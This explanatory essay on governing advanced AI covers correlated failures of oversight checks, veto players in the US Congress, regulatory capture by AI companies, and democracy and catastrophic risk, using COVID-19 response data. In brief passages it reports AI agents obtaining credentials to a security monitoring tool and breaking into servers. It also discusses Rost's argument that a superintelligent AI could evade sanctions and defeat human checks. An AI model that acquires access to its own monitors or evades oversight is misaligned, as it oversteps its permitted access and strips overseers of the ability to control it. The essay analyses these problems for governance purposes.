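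### When reviewers share a mistake

All the figures for the three reviewers assume that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that in half of all cases they rely on the same faulty instrument or the same consultant, and so reach the same verdict. In those cases, three reviewers are no better than one. Under the any-one rule, they would then miss 16.4 per cent of dangerous projects overall, about six times the 2.7 per cent they miss when their errors are independent. If they relied on a common source in only a tenth of cases, they would still miss 5.4 per cent, double the original rate.

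Adding reviewers does not solve this. If a shared verdict decides half of all cases and misses 30 per cent of the dangers among them, even a thousand reviewers will miss at least 15 per cent of all dangers. The second panel in the start-and-stop example has the same weakness if its members read the same report as the first panel, because they will tend to release the dangerous projects that the report makes look safe.

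A single failure can also disable several checks at once. For example, after OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool, the company could not safely treat that tool as independent of the systems it monitored.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that checks will fail together if people try to oversee AI that is far more capable than they are. He starts with central banks, whose experts usually know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. A central bank may reveal little of its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. They can also see whether inflation has met its target, and their own economists can judge the bank's explanation. The checks remain fairly independent, so a weakness in one doesn't necessarily spread to the others.

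Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. Publishing its reasoning would help only if people could follow it. Questioning the AI would help only if they could tell a good answer from a bad one. To punish or replace it, people would have to know when it had failed and stop it from evading the sanction. All three checks rely on people's ability to evaluate the AI, so they would weaken together if that ability failed, even though a constitution might list them separately.

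Rost's argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often oversight bodies fail together. Its conclusion also depends partly on his definition of a "radical" capability gap as one where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. This leaves open when, or whether, a real system will create such a gap. But oversight bodies can fail together even without superintelligence. If a company's board, auditor and regulator have only the company's own test results as evidence, a flaw in the tests can mislead all three.

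Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. This might help, but systems trained on similar data by similar methods may share blind spots and so miss the same errors. Checks that fail for different reasons are more useful than extra copies of the same check. For instance, a panel that reads a system's explanations cannot work if nobody understands the system's reasoning, but a limit on its computing power still can.

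### Veto players and Congress

A reviewer's veto stops a project, but a legislator's veto stops a new rule, so whatever the law already allows can continue. Each ministry in the imaginary virus commission has the legislator's kind of veto.

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before a country can change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as the members within each group agree more with one another. In *Veto Players* (2002), he identified the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president as the veto players under the US constitution. In countries with coalition governments, the parties in the coalition can also be veto players.

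The number of players who can veto a law matters less than the position of the one who is hardest to satisfy. For example, AI safety laws might be rated from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), with current law at 2, while the House wants a 7, the Senate a 5 and the president a 3. If each accepts anything closer to its own ideal than current law, the House will accept any law stricter than 2, the Senate anything between 2 and 8, and the president anything between 2 and 4, so only a law between 2 and 4 can pass. Adding a fourth veto player who wanted a 6 would change nothing, because that player would accept all of those laws too. But if the president preferred current law, no change could pass.

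Tsebelis calls this resistance to change "policy stability" and does not claim it is good or bad in itself. It suits people who like the status quo, but not those who need a quick response to a new problem. He also expects stability to make judges and officials more independent, because legislators find it harder to pass a law that overrules them.

An American AI statute must clear higher thresholds than in the three-player example. A bill needs a simple majority in the House, but 60 of the 100 senators must usually vote to end debate, so 41 can block it. Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A veto therefore stands if 34 senators or 146 representatives support it.

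Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, applied these thresholds to the Congress elected in November 2026. By his count, the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, it would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach, because concern about AI crosses party lines. President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and Wiblin expects an override to be very hard for any bill strong enough to matter.

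Wiblin wants Congress to slow AI development. One way he suggests to get round a presidential veto is to attach AI provisions to a bill that the government cannot easily do without, such as the annual defence bill. Tsebelis's model helps explain why this can work. A veto player compares a bill with what will happen if it fails, and usually the current law would continue. If a veto would leave the armed forces without a budget, the president may accept an AI provision that he would have rejected on its own. An industry could use the same tactic to weaken a safety rule.

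Congress can also hold hearings and require company staff to answer questions under oath without the president's agreement. Hearings could speed up detection and reporting, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous system. Wiblin guesses that stronger laws would require another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, to change Trump's mind or produce a supermajority. He therefore wants people to draft legislation now, while they have time to think. Having drafts ready would save time after a warning, but this plan depends on there being a warning that people survive.

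Once a strong law exists, the same thresholds make it hard to repeal. A president who supported the law could veto a repeal, and 34 senators could sustain the veto. But the thresholds would also make a badly designed law hard to fix, which would worsen the pacing problem.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* notes that political scientists tend to assume that governments with more veto players are better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. Delegation can reduce that trade-off. Congress could set an agency's mandate in a statute and let the agency's officials suspend a dangerous system within hours, without new legislation. Changing the mandate would still need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

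## How are institutions captured, and what resists it?

Companies have a large stake in how their regulator uses the power to suspend an AI system within hours. A company gains if officials seldom use that power, and gains even more if they use it only against its competitors.

### Why industries want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can compel people, which no company can, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from this power: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek barriers, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated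 American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Voters put up with this partly because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that America's quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American. Hardly anyone would spend a week fighting a rule to save $25, but an oil company with millions at stake would pay a team of lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to Mancur Olson, who thought that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

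Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, so he expected stricter limits where the railways' average haul was short. The data fitted this prediction, with the limit for four-wheel trucks about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average haul. Limits were also higher where more farmers owned trucks and where the roads were better. The railways' influence was clearer in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

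The railways were distorting the rules for another industry, and the same could happen with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups, as well as AI companies, might put pressure on a central AI regulator.

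Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Later writers have applied it very broadly. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed work on lobbying, coercive pressure and officials who move into industry, and defined capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. This definition would include a vaccine maker correctly warning a ministry about a contaminated batch, so it can't distinguish capture from useful advice.

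### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. By their definition, an industry has captured regulation if it deliberately directs the regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry did not merely benefit from this change but worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

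In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. This protected existing stations from competition, and later scholars treated it as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a re-examination of the case that found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard for proving capture, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did and intended falls short.

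Misdiagnosing capture can lead to the wrong remedy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, one columnist called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a rubber stamp for BP. Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry and given the agency aims that could conflict. Stopping its officials from taking oil jobs would not have removed that political pressure or reconciled those aims.

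Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, which does not. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth 100 and costs 30 to run. If industry influence removes 40 of the benefit, the rule still leaves the public 30 better off. If it removes 80, the public is 10 worse off and would do better to abolish the rule or start again with a new agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

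Weak capture is much less tolerable when a disaster would be final. If the annual probability of such a disaster is 1 per cent without a regulator, the probability of getting through a century is about 37 per cent. A sound regulator that cuts the annual probability to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of getting through the century to about 90 per cent, while a weakly captured regulator that only halves the annual probability raises that chance to about 61 per cent.

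Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may cause them to miss some real capture. That risk seems acceptable when deciding whether to condemn or close an agency. But the requirement is a poor guide for people designing a new agency, who can take precautions before anyone has tried to capture it.

### How influence reaches officials

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts industry influence into 15 mechanisms. Lobbying is the most visible, and includes meeting officials, testifying at hearings and giving money to election campaigns. Regulators need some of this contact, because companies often know best how a rule would work in practice. But companies can also lobby simply to cause delay, for example by filing repeated lawsuits against an agency or repeatedly stalling a committee that is writing a technical standard.

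Officials who hope to work for a company have a reason to please it, even if nobody mentions a job. Carpenter and Moss describe a commissioner at the US telecommunications regulator who was a pivotal vote in several decisions that suited the industry. About a year later, the commissioner left for a senior job at a regulated company. They find capture plausible in such cases but not proven. Some officials who want an industry job may be stricter as a result, because strict regulation lets them show future employers how good they are.

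Depending on companies for information can bias a regulator's decisions even when no favours are exchanged. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in very complex fields, even the most public-spirited regulator needs specialist information from the industry and may make decisions that seem to favour it. Companies can also limit what outsiders examine, as OpenAI did when it restricted the review of the Hugging Face attack to one week in July. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons, but a regulator who relied on that review would not have learned about the warning that staff misjudged in June.

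Legislators who favour an industry can give its regulator too little money to enforce its own rules. Companies can also pay for academic research, and so influence which questions the regulator's future advisers study.

An industry that controls the agenda may not need to influence the decision. If AI companies design the tests everyone uses to measure safety, a regulator can enforce its rules strictly and still overlook any danger the tests leave out. The legal scholar James Kwak describes a related problem, cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe helping it serves the public. He thinks officials are more easily persuaded by people in their own group or social circle, or people they look up to. Because these officials are honest, rules against bribery and conflicts of interest do little to prevent this.

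### Evidence on AI companies

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about corporate influence in the United States. The interviews were semi-structured: the researchers prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. The table lists the six channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
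|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems, measures and standards officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, meetings and testimony |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing which research and researchers advance |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to tell officials and what to withhold |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prominent people |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists or what they publish |

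The experts worried mainly that AI companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Stigler's theory emphasises the opposite danger, that established companies will want strict rules to keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them.

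The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. None of the experts represented the companies. The study also describes the debate as it was two years ago, before AI agents had broken into anyone's servers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that matched one or more of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns were claims that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. They also report large donations to political parties, public officials who own shares in companies they regulate,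 and former policymakers who now advise or work for AI companies.

Many of these cases would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced the body that enforces it. The claim that regulation stifles innovation may be true of some rules, and people with no stake in AI also make it. In October 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for deregulation, but concern about Europe's economy could explain that just as well as lobbying. The two studies give good evidence that AI companies try hard to influence policy, but much weaker evidence that they have captured any particular body.

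Accusations of capture can be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of seeking regulation for their own benefit. An alliance between an industry and campaigners is weak evidence of capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", who both wanted to ban legal sales of alcohol, one group for profit and the other on principle. A licensing law for frontier AI might win support from both safety campaigners and large companies that can easily afford a licence. The law could still be a good one, depending on whether it makes people safer and whether a version with cheaper licences for small firms would work equally well.

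### Why catastrophic risks are especially exposed

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and a high concentration of resources. Frontier AI meets all three. A handful of companies can organise much more easily than hundreds. They also have good reasons to keep some information secret, since details of a dangerous virus or a hacking method could help an attacker. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a regulator's decision was sound.

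Catastrophes are too rare to reveal a bad regulator quickly. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year under a sound regulator and 5 per cent under a captured one. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe is then about 90 per cent under the sound regulator and 60 per cent under the captured one, so the public can infer little from such a decade about which kind of regulator it has. A captured food agency that allowed hundreds of extra poisonings a month would be much easier to spot.

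Disasters also help the public overcome organised industries. After pollution at Love Canal in New York State became national news, the US Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 over the chemical industry's fierce objections. Moss and Carpenter also cite research showing that American mine safety regulators are more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Existential risks can produce this kind of correction only through near misses or smaller disasters.

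The possible victims include everyone alive and people not yet born, who cannot vote, donate or sue. Stigler's theory predicts that such a scattered group will have little influence, but the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull found that consumers and other scattered groups organise more often than the theory suggests, and that their legitimacy gives them influence. AI executives would also die in a human extinction, so their interests partly overlap with the public's. But a company keeps much of the profit if a gamble succeeds and bears only a tiny part of the loss if it kills everyone.

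### When the government is the threat

A government can also use a safety regulator to control companies or silence critics. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, and considers how a government might misuse this arrangement. It could spy on companies' capabilities, force them to work with intelligence services, demand secret access to their systems, or punish those that fell out of political favour. It could also punish critics, for instance by denying safety researchers access to AI models after they embarrassed a minister.

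To show that the danger is current, Mehta cites recent changes in American AI policy, including the revocation of the previous administration's executive order on AI. These changes show how quickly a government's aims can shift, but they are not examples of coercion. American officials also now have less protection if they resist. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's ability to protect officials at expert agencies from removal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A president who wanted an agency to favour one AI company or harass another could threaten to dismiss officials who refused.

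Mehta suggests legal limits on how the government may use the reports, court review, and sunset clauses. The coordinator would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities but not user data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An oversight board would include companies and civil society. Some of these safeguards could make capture easier. Seats on the board would help companies resist coercion but also give them another way to lobby. Collecting less data would give an abusive government less to misuse but make regulators more dependent on what companies chose to tell them.

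### Remedies and their costs

Moss and Carpenter conclude that many agencies already resist the worst forms of capture, some much better than others. This suggests that design can help.

The design advice in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture* includes an autonomous budget and annual reports to Congress. Separate funding stops legislators who favor an industry from weakening an agency by cutting its budget, and it need not slow any decision. The main drawback is that legislators lose a way to restrain an agency that abuses its power. If the money comes from a levy on AI companies, the agency also has a financial interest in their growth, unless the law fixes the amount.

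Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they join a company they regulated, make it harder for agencies to recruit experts. Suppose a specialist could earn $500,000 a year at an AI company and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year wait would cost her $600,000, so she might never take the public job. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, reports that regulators already struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. The agency could pay her during the wait, which would be expensive but would help it recruit her without dropping the rule.

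Rival sources of expertise make it harder for one company to control what a regulator knows. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing information among several regulators makes it harder for an industry to collude with them. But McCarty's work suggests that if experts are scarce, division could leave each regulator with too few and make it more dependent on the industry. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators to compete with one another. This would give a government more sources of data, but the private regulators would sell their services to AI companies and might help them cheat.

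Building expertise inside the agency may be a safer way to resist capture. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found that the health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated. They had developed their own scientific expertise, which strengthened their legitimacy and autonomy. A comparison of four agencies can't separate the effect of expertise from the other differences between regulating food and regulating guns. The agency would also have to start hiring experts years before an emergency.

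Public records of meetings, evidence and reasons let outsiders see who influenced a decision, and let courts strike down decisions based on poor evidence. Compiling them can be very slow. Caputo describes how American officials took three years to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles, because they processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. An emergency agency could record its reasons at once and publish them later, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

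Rotating inspectors between companies weakens personal ties, but if inspectors need a year to learn how a company works and move on after three, they spend a third of their time as beginners. Choosing overseers by lottery makes it hard for companies to win them over in advance, but the people chosen need time to learn and may depend heavily on whoever teaches them.

Procedures meant to prevent capture can also help an industry that wants no new rules, since each extra hearing can delay them. Moss and Carpenter think efforts to weaken or remove regulation are probably now more common than efforts to use it against competitors. A designer could therefore require more procedure to relax a safety rule than to tighten one. Agencies' failures to act also need review, and Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the White House office that reviews American regulations to examine them.

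### Does haste or delay help the lobbyists?

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislating in haste makes capture more likely. Lawmakers who know little about AI look for people who understand it, and the leading technology companies are ready to help. The less time lawmakers have, the harder it is to find other experts or check what the companies tell them.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. He expected it to grow more sympathetic to the railways with age and to protect them from "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records a prediction and does not prove that the commission behaved this way. It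 is still good evidence that a well-informed industry lawyer feared haste more than delay.

The Superfund law fits Olney's view, since the chemical industry lost when Congress acted amid public anger. Delay would probably have helped the industry, because lobbyists keep working after the public has lost interest. If public attention halves every two months, less than 2 per cent remains after a year.

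AI companies therefore seem to benefit from both haste and delay, because they can usually have a draft ready when legislators hurry and keep paying people to follow the issue when legislators are slow. Wiblin's plan to prepare draft laws before a crisis would help the companies' opponents, provided that independent experts write the drafts, because legislators would not have to borrow the industry's text. Someone would still have to read the final version closely. *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2023) warns that AI could help people write "micro-legislation", small provisions that quietly benefit one person or group, though Schneier thinks AI could also help to find them.

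Legislators can pass a rule quickly and set a date to reconsider it. If the rule expires on that date unless they renew it, an industry that opposes it only has to block the renewal vote, whereas if the rule continues unless they repeal it, the industry has to win a vote to repeal it.

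## Do democracies handle catastrophic risk worse than other systems?

An elected government can neglect a catastrophic risk even without corporate lobbying, because few voters may ask it to act. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that this is a reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice. Evidence from disasters gives their view only limited support. More democratic countries were somewhat slower to impose restrictions at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but studies of death tolls reach conflicting conclusions.

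### The case for political experiments

The argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about politics and psychology, but not who they will be or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote each and an equal right to hold public office.

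Porter and Gibbons's first premise is that people would care greatly about existential risk if they had to choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed. Nobody would want their ancestors to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6. Porter and Gibbons think that even a risk roughly a tenth as large would concern people choosing for their own generation alone.

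The second premise is that democracies suffer from voter ignorance, irrationality and short-termism. Learning about politics takes time and one vote almost never decides an election, so most voters reasonably stay ignorant. They also have little incentive to correct their biases, and may lose friends if they moderate a view their friends hold. Politicians who want to be re-elected favour benefits that voters will soon see, and leave the costs to people who cannot yet vote. These faults matter more for existential risks because most such risks are complex, unlikely in any one year, or far in the future.

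The third premise is that nobody knows which political system minimises existential risk. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so researchers can only study how well each system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Porter and Gibbons compare this to betting on a series of horse races without time to inspect the horses. A bettor who has seen that one horse is badly lame has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even if he knows little about the others.

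They conclude that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have reason to allow experiments with some non-democratic systems. A country might, for instance, give better-informed citizens more political power or choose its legislators by lot. It would still have to protect freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and everything else Rawls required except equal political liberty, so the argument does not support dictatorship.

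Porter and Gibbons claim only that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk, and that this is a significant reason to drop the requirement. They do not say which system is best, or deny that democracy is. Other reasons might outweigh theirs, such as the self-respect that Rawls thought people gain from political equality.

The claim is so modest that it is easy to accept but gives little guidance. It is doubtful that any system always minimises existential risk. That is a reason to experiment with other systems only if the experiments are reasonably safe, and Porter and Gibbons count a permanent, worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Their conditions would forbid an experimental government from oppressing anyone, but somebody would have to enforce those conditions, and citizens who had lost their votes would have one less way to do so.

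### Do other systems have the same faults?

Some causes of short-termism affect every government. Porter and Gibbons accept that people everywhere tend to neglect dangers they cannot see, and that most non-democracies would also have been badly unprepared for a much deadlier version of COVID-19. They argue that elections add another incentive to neglect the future. But an unelected ruler who fears a coup next month also has a reason to neglect it.

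Rulers who do not face elections or a free press can also hide a danger more easily. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an argument in *The Economist* that authoritarian governments may be poorly suited to problems that require information to flow freely. In the imaginary city that closed its markets after twelve days, a dictator who signed the order at once would have saved two hours. But if his doctors had waited two more days for fear of reporting bad news, the markets would have closed 46 hours later than they did.

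Porter and Gibbons can reply that they defend liberal non-democracies, which would keep a free press. This is a fair answer, but it leaves them with no track record to cite. Špecián, in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, observes that critics of democracy struggle to name an attractive real-world alternative. Today's democracies are also richer and more peaceful than today's non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons note that many scholars credit this success to liberal institutions rather than to voting. That may be correct, but it is hard to test because so few countries have had one without the other.

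### Can ignorant voters make good decisions?

Defenders of democracy often argue that a group can know more than its members. One version of the argument relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority among 101 voters will then be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 about 99.9 per cent of the time.

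If each voter instead has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the larger group will be right only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below 50 per cent on many important questions, including existential risk. They add that the right answer is often not on the ballot.

Špecián adds that random errors mostly cancel out in a large group, but a bias that everyone shares does not. Some people may also vote to show loyalty to their group rather than to get the answer right.

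Other defenders of democracy point out that voters can follow parties, newspapers or experts who know more than they do. Porter and Gibbons reply that finding a reliable guide also takes effort, and that voters often choose guides who entertain them or confirm their views.

These objections weaken the case for letting voters decide technical questions, such as how easily a virus spreads. They have much less force when the question is how much risk people are willing to bear, because no expert knows the correct answer for everyone else. In *Saving Democracy*, Sawhill proposes keeping equal votes while delegating more decisions to experts. The main danger, which regulators already face, is that experts who are free from voters may still depend on an industry.

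### Experiments within democracy

Špecián agrees that countries should try new political systems, but wants them to stay democratic. Writing about "anthropic risks", the dangers that human activity creates, he argues that people have explored only a small part of what democracy could be. By his definition, a democratic system must let all members of a society take part and must not let outsiders impose decisions on them. Today's elected parliaments are only one way to do that.

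Reformers have proposed dozens of changes to democracy, perhaps hundreds. One is quadratic voting, which gives each citizen a budget of credits to spend across several questions. The number of votes a citizen casts on a question is the square root of the credits spent on it, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. People who care strongly about a question can therefore have more influence on it, but each extra vote costs more than the last. This might help a minority worried about engineered viruses to outvote a majority with almost no interest in them, but it would equally help a minority with a strong but mistaken belief.

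Porter and Gibbons doubt that reforms will be enough, because a country that gave future people more protection could replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism. They also point out that some reforms, such as giving young people's votes extra weight, abandon equal political liberty anyway.

Špecián concedes that most of the proposals exist only on paper, and that even well-tested ones have made little difference to real politics. He therefore suggests a "digital playground", an online space where people could try out democratic systems, leave those that fail and improve those that work. Failures there would be survivable, a large advantage over experimenting with the government of a nuclear power. But people can easily leave an online community, so we could learn little from it about how a system would handle a quarantine or a war, when nobody can opt out.

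### Who should decide which risks matter?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) draw almost the opposite lesson from existential risk, that both research and policy should be more democratic. They think a "techno-utopian" approach dominates the field, combining the hope that technology will transform human beings, the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and the belief that effects on the far future can matter most.

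Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all these views, and that the views affect what counts as a risk. By Bostrom's definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Many people would not consider that comparable to extinction. They recommend studying how extinction could happen separately from the ethics of how bad it would be, and they want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly.

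Their main worry is "response risk", the risk that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe will do serious harm. For example, Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone about to use a weapon that could destroy civilisation. A government could use the same system to make itself impossible to remove. Suppose the surveillance cut the annual probability of such an attack from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent but added a 0.4 per cent annual probability of permanent tyranny. The total risk would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6 per cent.

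Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died in countries where the executive had more emergency provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation may reflect other differences between the countries that the adjustment missed, but it is still a reason not to assume that extra powers save lives.

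Cremer and Kemp give three reasons to democratise decisions about existential risk. The future of humanity concerns everyone, so everyone should have a say in it. Diverse groups can also judge better, a claim they base on a mathematical model and simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers could outperform a less diverse group whose members were individually more accurate. Finally, ordinary citizens would act as a fail-safe, because they would be unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a utopia. Cremer and Kemp want proposed policies to go through deliberative assemblies and then require approval from a wider group of citizens.

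The argument from diversity is open to the same objection as Condorcet's theorem. Porter and Gibbons note that a larger and more diverse group does better only if its members are competent enough, and that a small group of experts may still outperform it.

The fail-safe has also failed in two of Cremer and Kemp's own examples. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also gave the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Both happened under elected governments. Cremer and Kemp call existing democracies "deeply imperfect", so they could answer that proper deliberation would have prevented these measures. It might have, but a frightened public might also have approved them.

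Refusing to act can also carry a response risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that some people complain that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power. If voters reject nuclear power and their country burns more coal as a result, their caution has increased another risk. A cautious public helps prevent reckless decisions but does not necessarily choose the safest option.

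Public approval is best suited to lasting policies that impose a risk on everyone, such as permanent surveillance or a decision to build a dangerous technology. It is less suitable for research findings, because if researchers needed a majority's approval to warn of a danger, the majority could block an unwelcome warning. Cremer and Kemp do not propose such a requirement. They mainly want people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs to take part in the research, which could help the field notice its own mistakes.

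### How quickly democracies reacted to COVID-19

In early 2020 nearly every government faced the same new disease within a few weeks, so researchers could compare how fast they acted. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March. The researchers recorded when each country introduced any of five nationwide measures: school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement and public information campaigns.

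Sebhatu and colleagues timed each country from its first reported case. They estimated how various factors changed the rate at which countries adopted the measures, adjusting for differences such as income, hospital beds, population density and deaths from the disease. Each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy was associated with a rate about 6 per cent lower (hazard ratio 0.939, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.881 to 0.999).

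A difference of nine points, one standard deviation of the countries' scores, corresponds to a rate about 43 per cent lower, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 68 per cent lower. The evidence for a delay is therefore fairly weak, and it came mainly from school and workplace closures. The average score was 83, so the study mostly compared democracies with slightly stronger democracies and provides little evidence about dictatorships.

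Each additional country in the same region that had adopted a measure also raised the adoption rate by 32 per cent, enough to offset about four points on the democracy index. More democratic countries were especially likely to follow their neighbours. Almost 80 per cent of the countries introduced the same four measures within two weeks in March.

Studies of more countries also found that democracies were slower. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) used daily data for 173 countries from January 2020 to October 2021 and found that democratic governments introduced milder lockdowns and took longer to do so. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reviewed 94 articles from the first two years of the pandemic. It describes evidence that non-democracies had stricter measures before their first case. In that evidence, democracies caught up within a week,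 but even a week's delay can matter when cases are doubling every few days.

### Did slower countries do worse?

A government can act quickly and still choose the wrong measure. Sebhatu and colleagues did not test whether faster countries had fewer deaths, and they warn that countries which copied their neighbours may have locked down too early or too late. Closing schools and workplaces is costly, and people become less willing to comply over time. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, a comparison of 50 countries, found it unclear which measures had slowed the disease most.

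Counting deaths is harder than establishing when a lockdown began. A government can leave deaths out of its official COVID-19 figures, so researchers often use excess mortality, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the pandemic. This includes deaths that officials attributed to something else, but it requires a country to register all its deaths reliably and often, so the governments whose results are hardest to check are the most likely to be missing from the data. *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* compares official and excess deaths in 93 countries with reported data, and cautions that poor countries, which also tend to be more autocratic, are under-represented.

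Democracies and autocracies also differ in ways besides their political systems that affect how many people die. In *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024) compared 80 countries, adjusting for health spending, obesity, temperature, international ties, income and the share of people over 65. They used deaths from 2020, before vaccines were widely available, so early access to vaccines could not be mistaken for a good response. Even so, adjustments cannot guarantee that the remaining difference is due to the political system.

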